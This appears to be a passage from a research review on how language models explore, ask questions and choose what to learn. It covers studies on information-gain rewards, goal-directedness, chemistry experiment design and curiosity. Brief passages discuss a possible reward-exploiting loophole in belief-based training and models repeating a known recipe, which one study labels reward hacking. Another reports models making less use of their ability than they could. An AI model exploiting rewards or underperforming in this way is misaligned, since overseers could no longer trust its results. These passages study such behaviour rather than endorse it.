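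The model suggested questions and answered each one for every candidate, so the researchers could calculate each question's expected information gain. They built 55,000 pairs of questions, in which one question split the candidates evenly (a gain of 1 bit) and the other had a gain below 0.8 bits. *Preference training* then made the model more likely to ask the better question and less likely to ask the worse one. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate only the better questions.

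The table shows how often the model found the target in its first attempt at a game with eight candidates it hadn't seen in training.

| Candidates | Untrained | Imitation of good questions | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar categories | 57% | 47% | 69% |
| Everyday things | 51% | 42% | 61% |
| Celebrities | 71% | 47% | 72% |

In all three sets, preference training raised the average information gain per question, for example from 0.34 to 0.45 bits in the familiar categories. Successful games took about five questions instead of seven. The model trained by imitation also asked more informative questions in the games it won, but it won fewer games. Examples of good questions alone apparently didn't teach it how to finish a game.

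In a harder test with 29 candidates, preference training raised success from 17% to 31%, even though the average information gain fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.28 bits.

### Rewarding movement towards the answer

Expected information gain requires a list of candidates, which an open game doesn't have. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, avoid this by using the model's own predictions. During training, the program knows the hidden word. After each answer, it measures the probability *b* that the model gives this word as the answer to the game. The change in belief at turn *t* is

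Δ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁,

and the reward for the turn is

reward = outcome + λ × max(Δ, 0) + penalties.

The outcome part rewards winning, and λ sets the weight of the belief part. The penalties apply to invalid answers, repeated questions and each turn used. With the best weight found, 0.1, a question that raises the probability of the hidden word from 0.1% to 1% adds 0.1 × 2.3, or 0.23, to the reward. If the probability falls, the belief part is 0.

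For an ideal player, the average belief change equals the expected information gain. In the earlier example, where the answer is "yes" for eight of 64 candidates, the hidden word's probability rises from 1/64 to 1/8 after a "yes" or 1/56 after a "no". These changes are the same 3 and 0.19 bits as before, so they also average 0.54 bits.

A real model's beliefs can also move in the wrong direction, which creates a possible loophole. If the probability rises, falls and rises again, the model receives the belief reward for both rises but no penalty for the fall. The reported results show no sign of this exploit, since training reduced both the number of questions and the share of repeated ones.

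The researchers trained two small Qwen3 models without long reasoning. Both models first imitated examples from Gemini 2.0 Flash, then learned from either the outcome alone or the outcome plus changes in belief. They tested the models on 433 new hidden words, some of them difficult.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 10% | 13% |
| Imitation, then outcome reward | 17% | 24% |
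| Imitation, then outcome and belief reward | 25% | 34% |

The paper's appendix gives 36% instead of 34% for the last result. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, without this training, found 14% of the words.

The belief reward probably accounts for only part of the improvement over the outcome reward. The outcome-only method scored each game as a whole, while the new method also scored each turn separately. After reinforcement learning, the 1.7B model won more games, but the probability it gave the right word rose about as quickly during a game as before. In the 4B model, that probability rose faster than before.

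The trained models still asked some useless questions. In a game where the answer was Honeycrisp apples, the 4B model learned that the fruit was "an apple, pear, or orange", but then asked about bananas, grapes, cherries, mangoes and other fruits. It won on its nineteenth question by asking whether the fruit was a Honeycrisp, a McIntosh or a cider apple. The game accepted this as a correct guess, so the success rates include some wins that were judged leniently.

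Training collapsed when λ, the weight on the belief reward, was 0.5 or higher, so the belief reward worked only as a small addition to the reward for winning.

### What carries over to other tasks

Auzina and colleagues also tested their models on tasks the models hadn't been trained on. The next table shows how much more often the models trained with the belief reward succeeded on one attempt than those trained on the outcome alone.

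| Task | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | +3.6 points | +12.6 points |
| Murder mystery with five suspects | +24.5 points | +28.5 points |
| Finding the cause of a customer's problem | +5.1 points | +11.1 points |

The models also did better at asking about a user's preferences before answering a request. The 4B model's advantage over outcome training grew to 26 points in Twenty Questions when the limit was 50 turns instead of 20.

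In one customer-service game, a worn engine mount made the car shake when standing still. The model with the belief reward asked about the engine and found the fault in ten questions. The other model used up its turns asking about the make of the car. The simulated customer made this harder by calling it a Honda in some answers and a Toyota in others.

In all these tasks, as in the training game, the model finds out something hidden by asking one question after another. In *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a wider range of ten kinds of task, including Twenty Questions, Battleship, Wordle, Minesweeper and a bandit in which the model had to name the best arm at the end. Most of these tasks have no known expert algorithm to imitate, so the researchers let the model make many varied attempts at each one. They then trained it to prefer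 an attempt that succeeded in the fewest turns over one that failed or took much longer. They report that the model also improved on kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

This method rewards only success and speed, despite the word "curious" in the paper's title. The model is therefore rewarded for any question it asks in a successful attempt, even one that revealed nothing.

Transfer was weaker in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), which examines whether agents that work with software follow up on what they discover in their surroundings, a behavior it calls "environmental curiosity". The study trained copies of one model on command-line tasks, everyday apps or fixing code. Training on similar tasks sometimes helped, but the curiosity did not carry over from one domain to another.

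Narrow training also reduced the variety of solutions. On the app tasks, the model trained on similar tasks did better with a single attempt, but the model trained on the broader command-line tasks did better when both had several attempts. This resembles the bandit results, in which training improved average performance but made the models more likely to settle on one option too early.

### Reward for winning and reward for information

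When training rewards only the outcome, gathering information increases the reward only if it leads to a better result. The model could therefore learn to seek information as an instrumental goal. But the same reward would also reinforce a fixed routine, such as trying every arm twice and then staying with the best.

The horizon task could help distinguish these, since a fixed routine would not change with the number of rounds left. Chen and colleagues tested longer games, but the prompt they published doesn't include the number of rounds left, so the model had no direct way to adjust to it.

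Rewarding a model for gaining information could teach it to seek information for its own sake. The question-asking studies can't show whether this happened, because informative questions usually also help the model win, and the belief reward was combined with a reward for winning and a penalty for each turn. A better test would measure how often the trained models give up points for an answer that can't help them win. If the model trained with the belief reward did this more often than the one trained only on the outcome, that would be evidence that the belief reward had taught it to seek even useless information.

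We would need such a test because a model doesn't necessarily learn the behavior its training rewards. The algorithmic reward gave Qwen credit for agreeing with an algorithm that keeps returning to neglected arms, but the model learned a formula that can lead it to stop choosing them permanently.

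## Effort, stated intent and internal signals

A model that explores poorly may be unable to explore well, or it may have the ability and not use it. The knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2, which often gave an untried button the highest score and then pressed another, suggests that poor exploration isn't always due to a lack of ability. A few studies test this more directly by measuring a model's ability separately from its behaviour, reading the reasons it wrote down, or looking for signs of uncertainty inside the network. Other studies let models choose what to learn.

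### Measuring blocks with a noisy ruler

A model can score low because it lacks ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) compared each model's results with what its own measured ability would allow, to separate these causes. They measured *goal-directedness*, which they define as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal".

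In their information-gathering task, the model has three, four or five blocks and must build the tallest possible tower from two of them. Each block is 5 to 10 cm tall. The model can measure any block any number of times, but a reading is typically off by about 10% of the height. The model is told in the prompt that readings may be noisy and that it can take an unlimited number of them.

Averaging repeated measurements makes comparisons much more reliable. Suppose one block is 8 cm tall and another 8.5 cm. After one reading of each, the taller block has the higher reading only about two thirds of the time. After nine readings of each, it has the higher average 90% of the time.

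The formula is

goal-directedness = (actual height − random height) / (height at full ability − random height),

where each height is the average over many towers. The random height comes from stacking two blocks at random. To estimate the height at full ability, the researchers

1. give the model the separate task of finding the height of a single block, and record its errors;
2. add errors drawn from this record to the true heights of the blocks in the tower task;
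3. have a program stack the two blocks that now look tallest, and note the true height of the tower;
4. repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

With four blocks, a random tower is 15 cm tall on average and the best possible one is 17 cm. Suppose a model's towers should average 16.8 cm given its errors in measuring single blocks, but they average only 16.2 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if its towers are at least as tall as expected from its errors.

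### Fewer measurements in a larger task

The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring height was a step towards building a tower than when it was the whole task. Most models also built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness.

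In one game, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of roughly equal height from five blocks. It measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements. It then added, "However, for now, I'll proceed" and built towers that could have been closer in height.

Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash either to "really go for it" or that "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". The first message improved its towers and the second made them worse, especially with five blocks. Telling a model to try harder doesn't teach it to measure, so at least part of the shortfall probably wasn't due to a lack of ability. The researchers also report that even the encouraged model stayed far below the level its ability allowed. This seems to conflict with their main results, in which the same model came close to that level on this task.

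The study left out reasoning models after trying them, because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. Its findings therefore don't cover the kind of model that has explored best in several other studies.

### Why a model might stop measuring

Taking fewer measurements isn't always a mistake. To build the tallest tower, a player needs to know which blocks are tallest but not their exact heights. In one game with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured the two that looked tallest four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best possible tower. The formula allows for this because it compares only the towers, not the number of measurements.

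Models often do worse as a conversation gets longer, which could also explain the result. To check, the researchers had the Gemini models measure the blocks one after another within a single conversation before asking for the tower. The models generally built better towers this way than when they organised the whole task themselves, so conversation length is not the main cause.

But this check does not test whether the model can judge when its estimates are accurate enough to tell the blocks apart, which the tower task requires. With a single block, the stated goal is an accurate height, and in the guided version the researchers decide when the model should work on each height. A model might estimate heights well but misjudge how accurate they need to be, and the formula would count this as a lack of goal-directedness.

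Other goals may also compete with the task. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their output short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. A model that stops early may be at least partly following its training.

Whatever its cause, the drop is evidence against the idea that these models seek information for its own sake. Measurements were free and unlimited in both tasks, so a model that did so would have had no reason to take fewer height measurements when it also had to build a tower. The drop is consistent with a model gathering only as much information as the task seems to require.

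### Choosing experiments in chemistry and biology

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, conclude instead that newer models intend to explore but lack the skill. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The tasks used seven sets of published results on proteins, chemical reactions, short peptides, solar-cell materials and catalysts.

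In one task, the model looks for the best conditions for a reaction that joins two molecules. It chooses one of 4 bases, 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the metal catalyst and change how it works), 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, which makes 1,728 possible recipes. In each of ten rounds, the model proposes five recipes and a program looks up their results. The model can test only 50, about 3% of the total.

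The researchers varied how much the prompt revealed. One version gave the real names and properties of the chemicals, another used labels such as "ligand_1" instead of the names, and a third replaced all the chemistry with unrelated words for things like cars and trees. The models played with and without written reasoning. They also played as *agents* with a statistical tool that predicts the result of every untested recipe and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent could have the tool rank recipes greedily, by UCB or by a similar rule.

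To measure exploration, Akke and colleagues fitted a formula much like the one Zhang and colleagues used for bandits:

probability of choosing a recipe ∝ exp(V × predicted result + U × uncertainty).

Both quantities are on a standard scale and come from a single statistical model. With the real names, the reasoning models had a U of about −3. This means that if two recipes had the same predicted result but one was a standard deviation more uncertain, a model was only about a twentieth as likely to choose the more uncertain one as the other.

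A player can have a negative U without disliking uncertainty, because promising recipes usually resemble ones already tested. Even a greedy program that ignores uncertainty tends to choose recipes with fairly certain predictions. But the reasoning models had a lower U than the greedy program and every other program that makes predictions. They also proposed recipes closer to those listed in the prompt than any program did, except one that just changes a single component of the best recipe so far.

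### Writing about exploration and staying close

The models' written reasoning gives a very different impression. GPT-5-mini extracted hypotheses from it and classified them as exploiting a good option, exploring an unknown one or avoiding a bad one. It found exploration in 92% of the texts, and about 40% of the hypotheses it could classify were exploratory.

In a separate step, GPT-5-mini gave each text a score between 0 and 1 for how much the model intended to explore. Akke and colleagues compared this score with three measures of the recipes the model then proposed, after correcting for the fact that exploring is easier in early rounds:

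- *Novelty* is the share of components that differ from the most similar recipe already tested. Changing only the solvent in a five-part recipe gives a novelty of 0.2.
- *Rarity* is high if the recipe's components have seldom appeared in earlier recipes.
- *Coverage gain* is the share of all available components that the model used for the first time in that round.

For the reasoning models, intent did not correlate with novelty or rarity and had only a weak positive correlation with coverage gain. For the agents with the statistical tool, intent correlated positively with all three measures.

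The models may have held on to their prior beliefs about chemistry. One test of this used GPT-5-mini to estimate from each text how likely the model thought each component was to be part of the best recipe. It then compared how far these beliefs moved with how much uncertainty fell. For an ideal learner, the two are equal on average.

If beliefs about which of two solvents to choose go from 50% each to 90% and 10%, the movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Uncertainty, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared beliefs, falls by the same amount, from 0.50 to 0.18. If the beliefs then return to 50% each, the total movement is 0.64 but uncertainty is back where it started. This can happen to an ideal learner, but not regularly. The models' beliefs moved too much with all three kinds of prompt, even after a correction for errors in the estimates. The models overreacted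 to new results, so a failure to update their beliefs doesn't explain why they explored so little.

### Is it a gap in competence?

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models honestly intend to explore and act on that intention, but can't identify the recipes that would teach them most. The researchers attribute this failure to "context-stickiness", a tendency to base decisions on the examples already in the prompt.

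The evidence that the models act on their stated intentions is fairly good. In the early rounds, the models used about 70% to 85% of the components they wrote that they should explore, compared with 10% to 20% of those they wrote that they should avoid. The researchers also report that 94% of exploratory hypotheses mentioned at least one component that the model then used. This is weaker evidence, because with five recipes and only three temperatures, almost any temperature a model mentions is likely to be used.

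A model can act on a hypothesis it has stated and still explore little. For example, it might write that a certain ligand is worth trying, then swap it into the best recipe so far. This follows the stated plan but leaves four of the five components unchanged. Changing one thing at a time is standard advice for laboratory work, so a model that imitates scientific writing would tend to do this regardless of what the experiment is meant to test.

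One case doesn't fit the conclusion well. In the reaction described above, the best ligand was CgMe-PPh. GPT-5.4 often described it as a possible "high-value exploration target" but also as "unknown, high risk", and chose it in less than half of the rounds where it mentioned it. When the prompt replaced the names with unrelated words, the ligand appeared in 48.5% of GPT-5.4's recipes, compared with 5.6% under its real name. The model was therefore able to choose the ligand, but with the real name it preferred the much better known X-Phos.

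The results with the tool also count against the competence claim. The tool calculates which recipes are uncertain, so the models don't have to work this out themselves. If they lacked only this skill, the tool should have raised their U to the level of the programs that seek out uncertain recipes, but U rose only about halfway there.

The researchers then removed the list of past results from the agents' prompts and switched off a filter in the tool. The tool still learned from past results, so the agents could use them indirectly. After these changes, U reached the range of Thompson sampling, and the agents' stated intent matched their choices more closely. Tests showed that removing the list had a much larger effect than switching off the filter.

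The recovery is less complete on other measures. The next table compares the agents' novelty, with the real names in the prompt, to the novelty of choosing untested recipes at random. The figures are midpoints of the reported ranges, and the agents' figures come only from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Player | Novelty compared with random choice |
|---|---|
| Agent with the list of results | −0.30 |
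| Agent without the list | −0.25 |
| Greedy program | −0.25 |
| UCB program | −0.15 |

Without the list, the agents proposed recipes about as new as the greedy program's. Akke and colleagues ran this test only on agents that had the tool, and these agents depended on its rankings when they didn't have the list. Some of the added exploration may therefore come from the tool. The test doesn't show that a model without a tool would explore more if it saw less of its own history.

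Akke and colleagues also tested whether telling the models to explore would help, as it should if they simply preferred not to. They added a sentence asking the model to consider every candidate and to think about reducing uncertainty for later rounds. U rose slightly, but novelty, rarity and coverage gain did not change significantly. In Austin and colleagues' three-armed bandit, by contrast, an instruction to explore greatly reduced regret, but there the model only had to pick an arm it hadn't tried. Instructions may work when exploring is easy but fail when the model has to find a few informative recipes among hundreds or thousands. That would support the competence claim, but Akke and colleagues tested only one such sentence and say this is too little for a stronger conclusion.

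### How far to trust the stated intent

The argument depends on GPT-5-mini's scores for the intent stated in the reasoning. These scores agreed well with those of two other models (correlations of 0.71 to 0.84), but much less with the number of exploratory hypotheses that GPT-5-mini extracted from the same texts (0.24). Both checks used only GPT-5.4 on one dataset. Unreliable scores would weaken any correlation between intent and behaviour, but these scores can't be pure noise, because they correlated with the agents' choices.

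Even if the reader makes no mistakes, the 92% figure reflects only what the models wrote. The prompt told them to test hypotheses to "maximize discovery potential" and to explain their strategy for the campaign. A model that follows these instructions, or that writes the way chemists write, will mention exploration often. The figure therefore shows that the models know exploration belongs in such a plan, but it is weak evidence that they want to reduce their uncertainty.

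More exploration might not have improved the scores either. Removing the list of past results did not clearly change them. With 50 experiments and a score that rewards finding good recipes early, staying near a good recipe may be a reasonable strategy on some datasets.

Besides competence and preference, a habit that comes from predicting text could explain the pull towards examples in the prompt. Such a habit would affect choices regardless of the model's preferences, and it could persist even when a tool supplies the missing calculation. GPT-3 and the smallest Gemma 2 model had a similar bias towards whatever appeared most often in the prompt. Of the three explanations, habit best fits the agents that had uncertainty estimates and still stayed close to the list.

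Measuring a block again is easy, and the models in the tower task had shown they could do it, so a lack of measuring skill can't explain why they stopped early. Finding an informative recipe is hard, and Akke and colleagues did not separately test whether a model could recognise one. They could have asked each model which of two recipes had the less predictable result, then compared its answers with its choices.

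### The alchemy game

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively*, had earlier studied exploration without a fixed target. They used *Little Alchemy 2*, a video game in which the player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two elements at a time to create new ones. The game has 720 elements. The same pair always gives the same result, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) produce anything.

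The models had 500 attempts each. People discovered 42 elements on average in as many attempts.

| Player | Elements discovered |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did far better than people, and DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, came close to the human level. Giving GPT-4o a longer prompt with instructions to reason step by step, reflect on past attempts and avoid repeating them did not significantly improve its results. The game is popular, so its recipes are likely to appear in training text, and o1 may have remembered some of them.

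Pan and colleagues then estimated what drove the choice of elements. They gave each element an uncertainty value,

uncertainty = √(log *T* / (*t* + 1)),

where *T* is the number of attempts so far and *t* is how often the player has used the element. They also gave each element a value for *empowerment*, which reflects how many new elements it can lead to. In this game, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

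Except for o1, the models gave empowerment almost no weight, much less than people did. They relied mainly on uncertainty, and more so at higher temperatures. This seems to contradict the bandit studies, in which models without long reasoning gave uncertainty little weight. The o1 model gave both empowerment and uncertainty more weight than people did.

However, the uncertainty value is a poor measure of what the player doesn't know. It measures how rarely the player has used an element, but the player's knowledge depends on which pairs it has tried, since one attempt reveals everything about a pair. An element used ten times may still have hundreds of untested partners. By this measure, a model that repeats itself less will appear to seek uncertainty, and a higher temperature reduces repetition. Pan and colleagues found that the models repeated fewer old pairs at higher temperatures, but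 most of the new pairs they tried produced nothing.

### Early and late layers in Llama

To find out why most models neglected empowerment, the researchers looked inside Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They used *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In each layer, they looked for the feature that best matched a given quantity.

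The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2 (correlation 0.73), and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72 (correlation 0.55). The feature that best predicted the model's choices was in layer 1. Pan and colleagues infer that the model may choose before it has processed empowerment, which they call thinking too fast.

They also switched off the best-matching features. Without the empowerment feature, the model gave empowerment even less weight than before. Without the uncertainty feature, most of its answers were invalid, leaving too few to analyse.

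The first result conflicts with the idea that the model decides early, because switching off a feature in layer 72 should make no difference if the choice were final after the first layers. The second result shows that the model needs the early feature to play at all, but not that it uses the feature to seek information. An element's uncertainty value depends on how often the player has used it, and therefore on how often its name appears in the list of past attempts. An early layer could track repeated words without representing uncertainty.

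The findings still suggest that Llama has some information about empowerment that hardly affects its choices. That would be a failure to use knowledge, similar to the knowing-doing gap, though a correlation of 0.55 could have other explanations.

### Choosing what to learn

In all these tasks, the model is given a goal. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) instead let the player choose a goal in every round. They compared five models with 175 people who had played the same game in an earlier study.

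The player is an alchemist's apprentice who can try to brew any of six potions. Each potion requires either two or four ingredients in the right order. The player picks a potion and its ingredients, then learns whether the recipe was correct. After some practice with assigned potions, the player has 144 rounds of free choice, followed by a test on all the recipes. People didn't know about this test, and they received no extra pay or course credit for learning any recipe.

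Because a correct recipe always works, brewing a known potion again provides no information. A player looking for an unknown two-ingredient recipe has 12 possibilities, and the first try provides 0.41 bits of information on average. This makes the game a fairly direct test of whether a player learns things nobody has asked it to learn.

People spread their choices widely over the six potions, with an entropy of 2.4 bits out of a possible 2.6. They brewed the chosen potion correctly in 40% of the free rounds and got 64% right on the test. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, and Qwen3-32B succeeded more often than people in the free rounds but did worse on the test. Both models often found one recipe and kept using it, and they preferred the easier potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout the potion task but much better when acrobatic moves replaced the potions. Centaur, the Llama model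 trained on psychology experiments, didn't choose goals the way people do either.

Molinaro and colleagues describe the repeated brewing as reward hacking, which usually means getting a reward in a way its designer didn't intend. That seems too harsh, because the rules didn't require the player to learn all the recipes. Repeating a recipe that works is reasonable if the goal is taken to be making successful potions. The repetition is still evidence against a general drive to reduce uncertainty, which should have led the model to try the unknown recipes.

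Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved differently. It scored almost perfectly on the test, so it had learned nearly all the recipes without being told to. When asked to reason step by step, it repeated potions less often and cycled regularly through all six, even more than people did. It may have valued knowing the recipes, but it may also have guessed that an experiment with six potions would test all six, or imitated a conscientious apprentice. Curiosity can't be the whole explanation, because going through recipes it already knew gave it no new information.

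Step-by-step reasoning also reduced the drop between the free rounds and the test for GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, though their choice of potions changed little. Telling the models to act like the human participants had little effect. The main conclusions held when invented words replaced the potions and ingredients, and when GPT-5.4 played the human version of the game on a screen.

### What would count as curiosity

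Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* that no amount of varied behaviour makes today's language model agents curious. The model's weights stay fixed during a task, so the same text always gives the same probabilities for the next word. A higher temperature or a search over many answers changes how a program samples from those probabilities, and new observations change the text, but none of these changes the model. The researchers conclude that these agents explore "stochastically", meaning by chance variation.

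The definition builds on decades of work on artificial curiosity. Early programs received a reward for observations they had failed to predict. A well-known flaw was that such a program would watch random noise on a television forever. Later programs received a reward for getting better at prediction, so noise soon stopped earning a reward because it can't be learned.

From this tradition, Amayuelas and colleagues derive four requirements for a curious agent:

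- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its prompt.

A fifth requirement, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate, applies only to open-ended curiosity. By this definition, an agent studying a new material is curious if it predicts what each experiment would show under each hypothesis, runs the experiment that best separates the hypotheses, and carries forward what it learned. An agent that only generates varied hypotheses and tests them in any order doesn't meet the definition.

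In a system called WorldLLM, a language model keeps a set of written hypotheses about an environment and revises them as results come in. The system chooses actions only by how much they should help improve the hypotheses. As with BED-LLM, the code around the model makes the system seek information.

### Objections to the definition

Fixed weights don't rule out learning during a game, because a fixed function can learn if its input includes the history. UCB's code doesn't change during a game either, but it learns which arm is best by applying the same formula each round to a longer list of results.

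Amayuelas and colleagues anticipate a version of this objection. They accept that a model can make better predictions by reading its own growing history, which may satisfy the first two requirements. But they reply that the model still doesn't choose actions in order to improve its predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the history no longer fits in the prompt. They also mention work by Elmoznino and colleagues, who trained a program to choose observations that would help a fixed language model learn from its prompt. This worked only when the actions did not change the environment.

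One reply to the objection that training changes the weights is that this usually happens between tasks, while a curious agent has to revise its predictions before its next action.

The memory requirement is open to dispute. A person who can't form lasting memories can still be curious during a conversation, even though they will soon forget the answers. Remembering what one has learned makes curiosity more useful, but it isn't obviously part of wanting to know.

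Whether models act in order to learn is an empirical question. Amayuelas and colleagues say that when the relevant computation may happen inside a network, a lack of evidence for curiosity means only that nobody has demonstrated it. By that standard, their statement that current agents "do not explore curiously" is too strong for a reasoning model that decides on its own what to try.

They propose a test for this requirement. When two actions are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when the experimenter switches off the signal that rewards learning. The second part is hard to test in an ordinary language model because nobody knows where such a signal would be, or whether it exists. The first part resembles the horizon task with one choice left and equal average payouts, where GPT-3 favoured the machine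 it had more information about.

A model could also fail this test because it can't tell which action is more informative. One remedy, based on the method of Everitt and colleagues, is to measure that ability first. If a model can reliably say which of two actions is more informative, but shows no preference for that action when both give the same reward, inability is no longer a good explanation.
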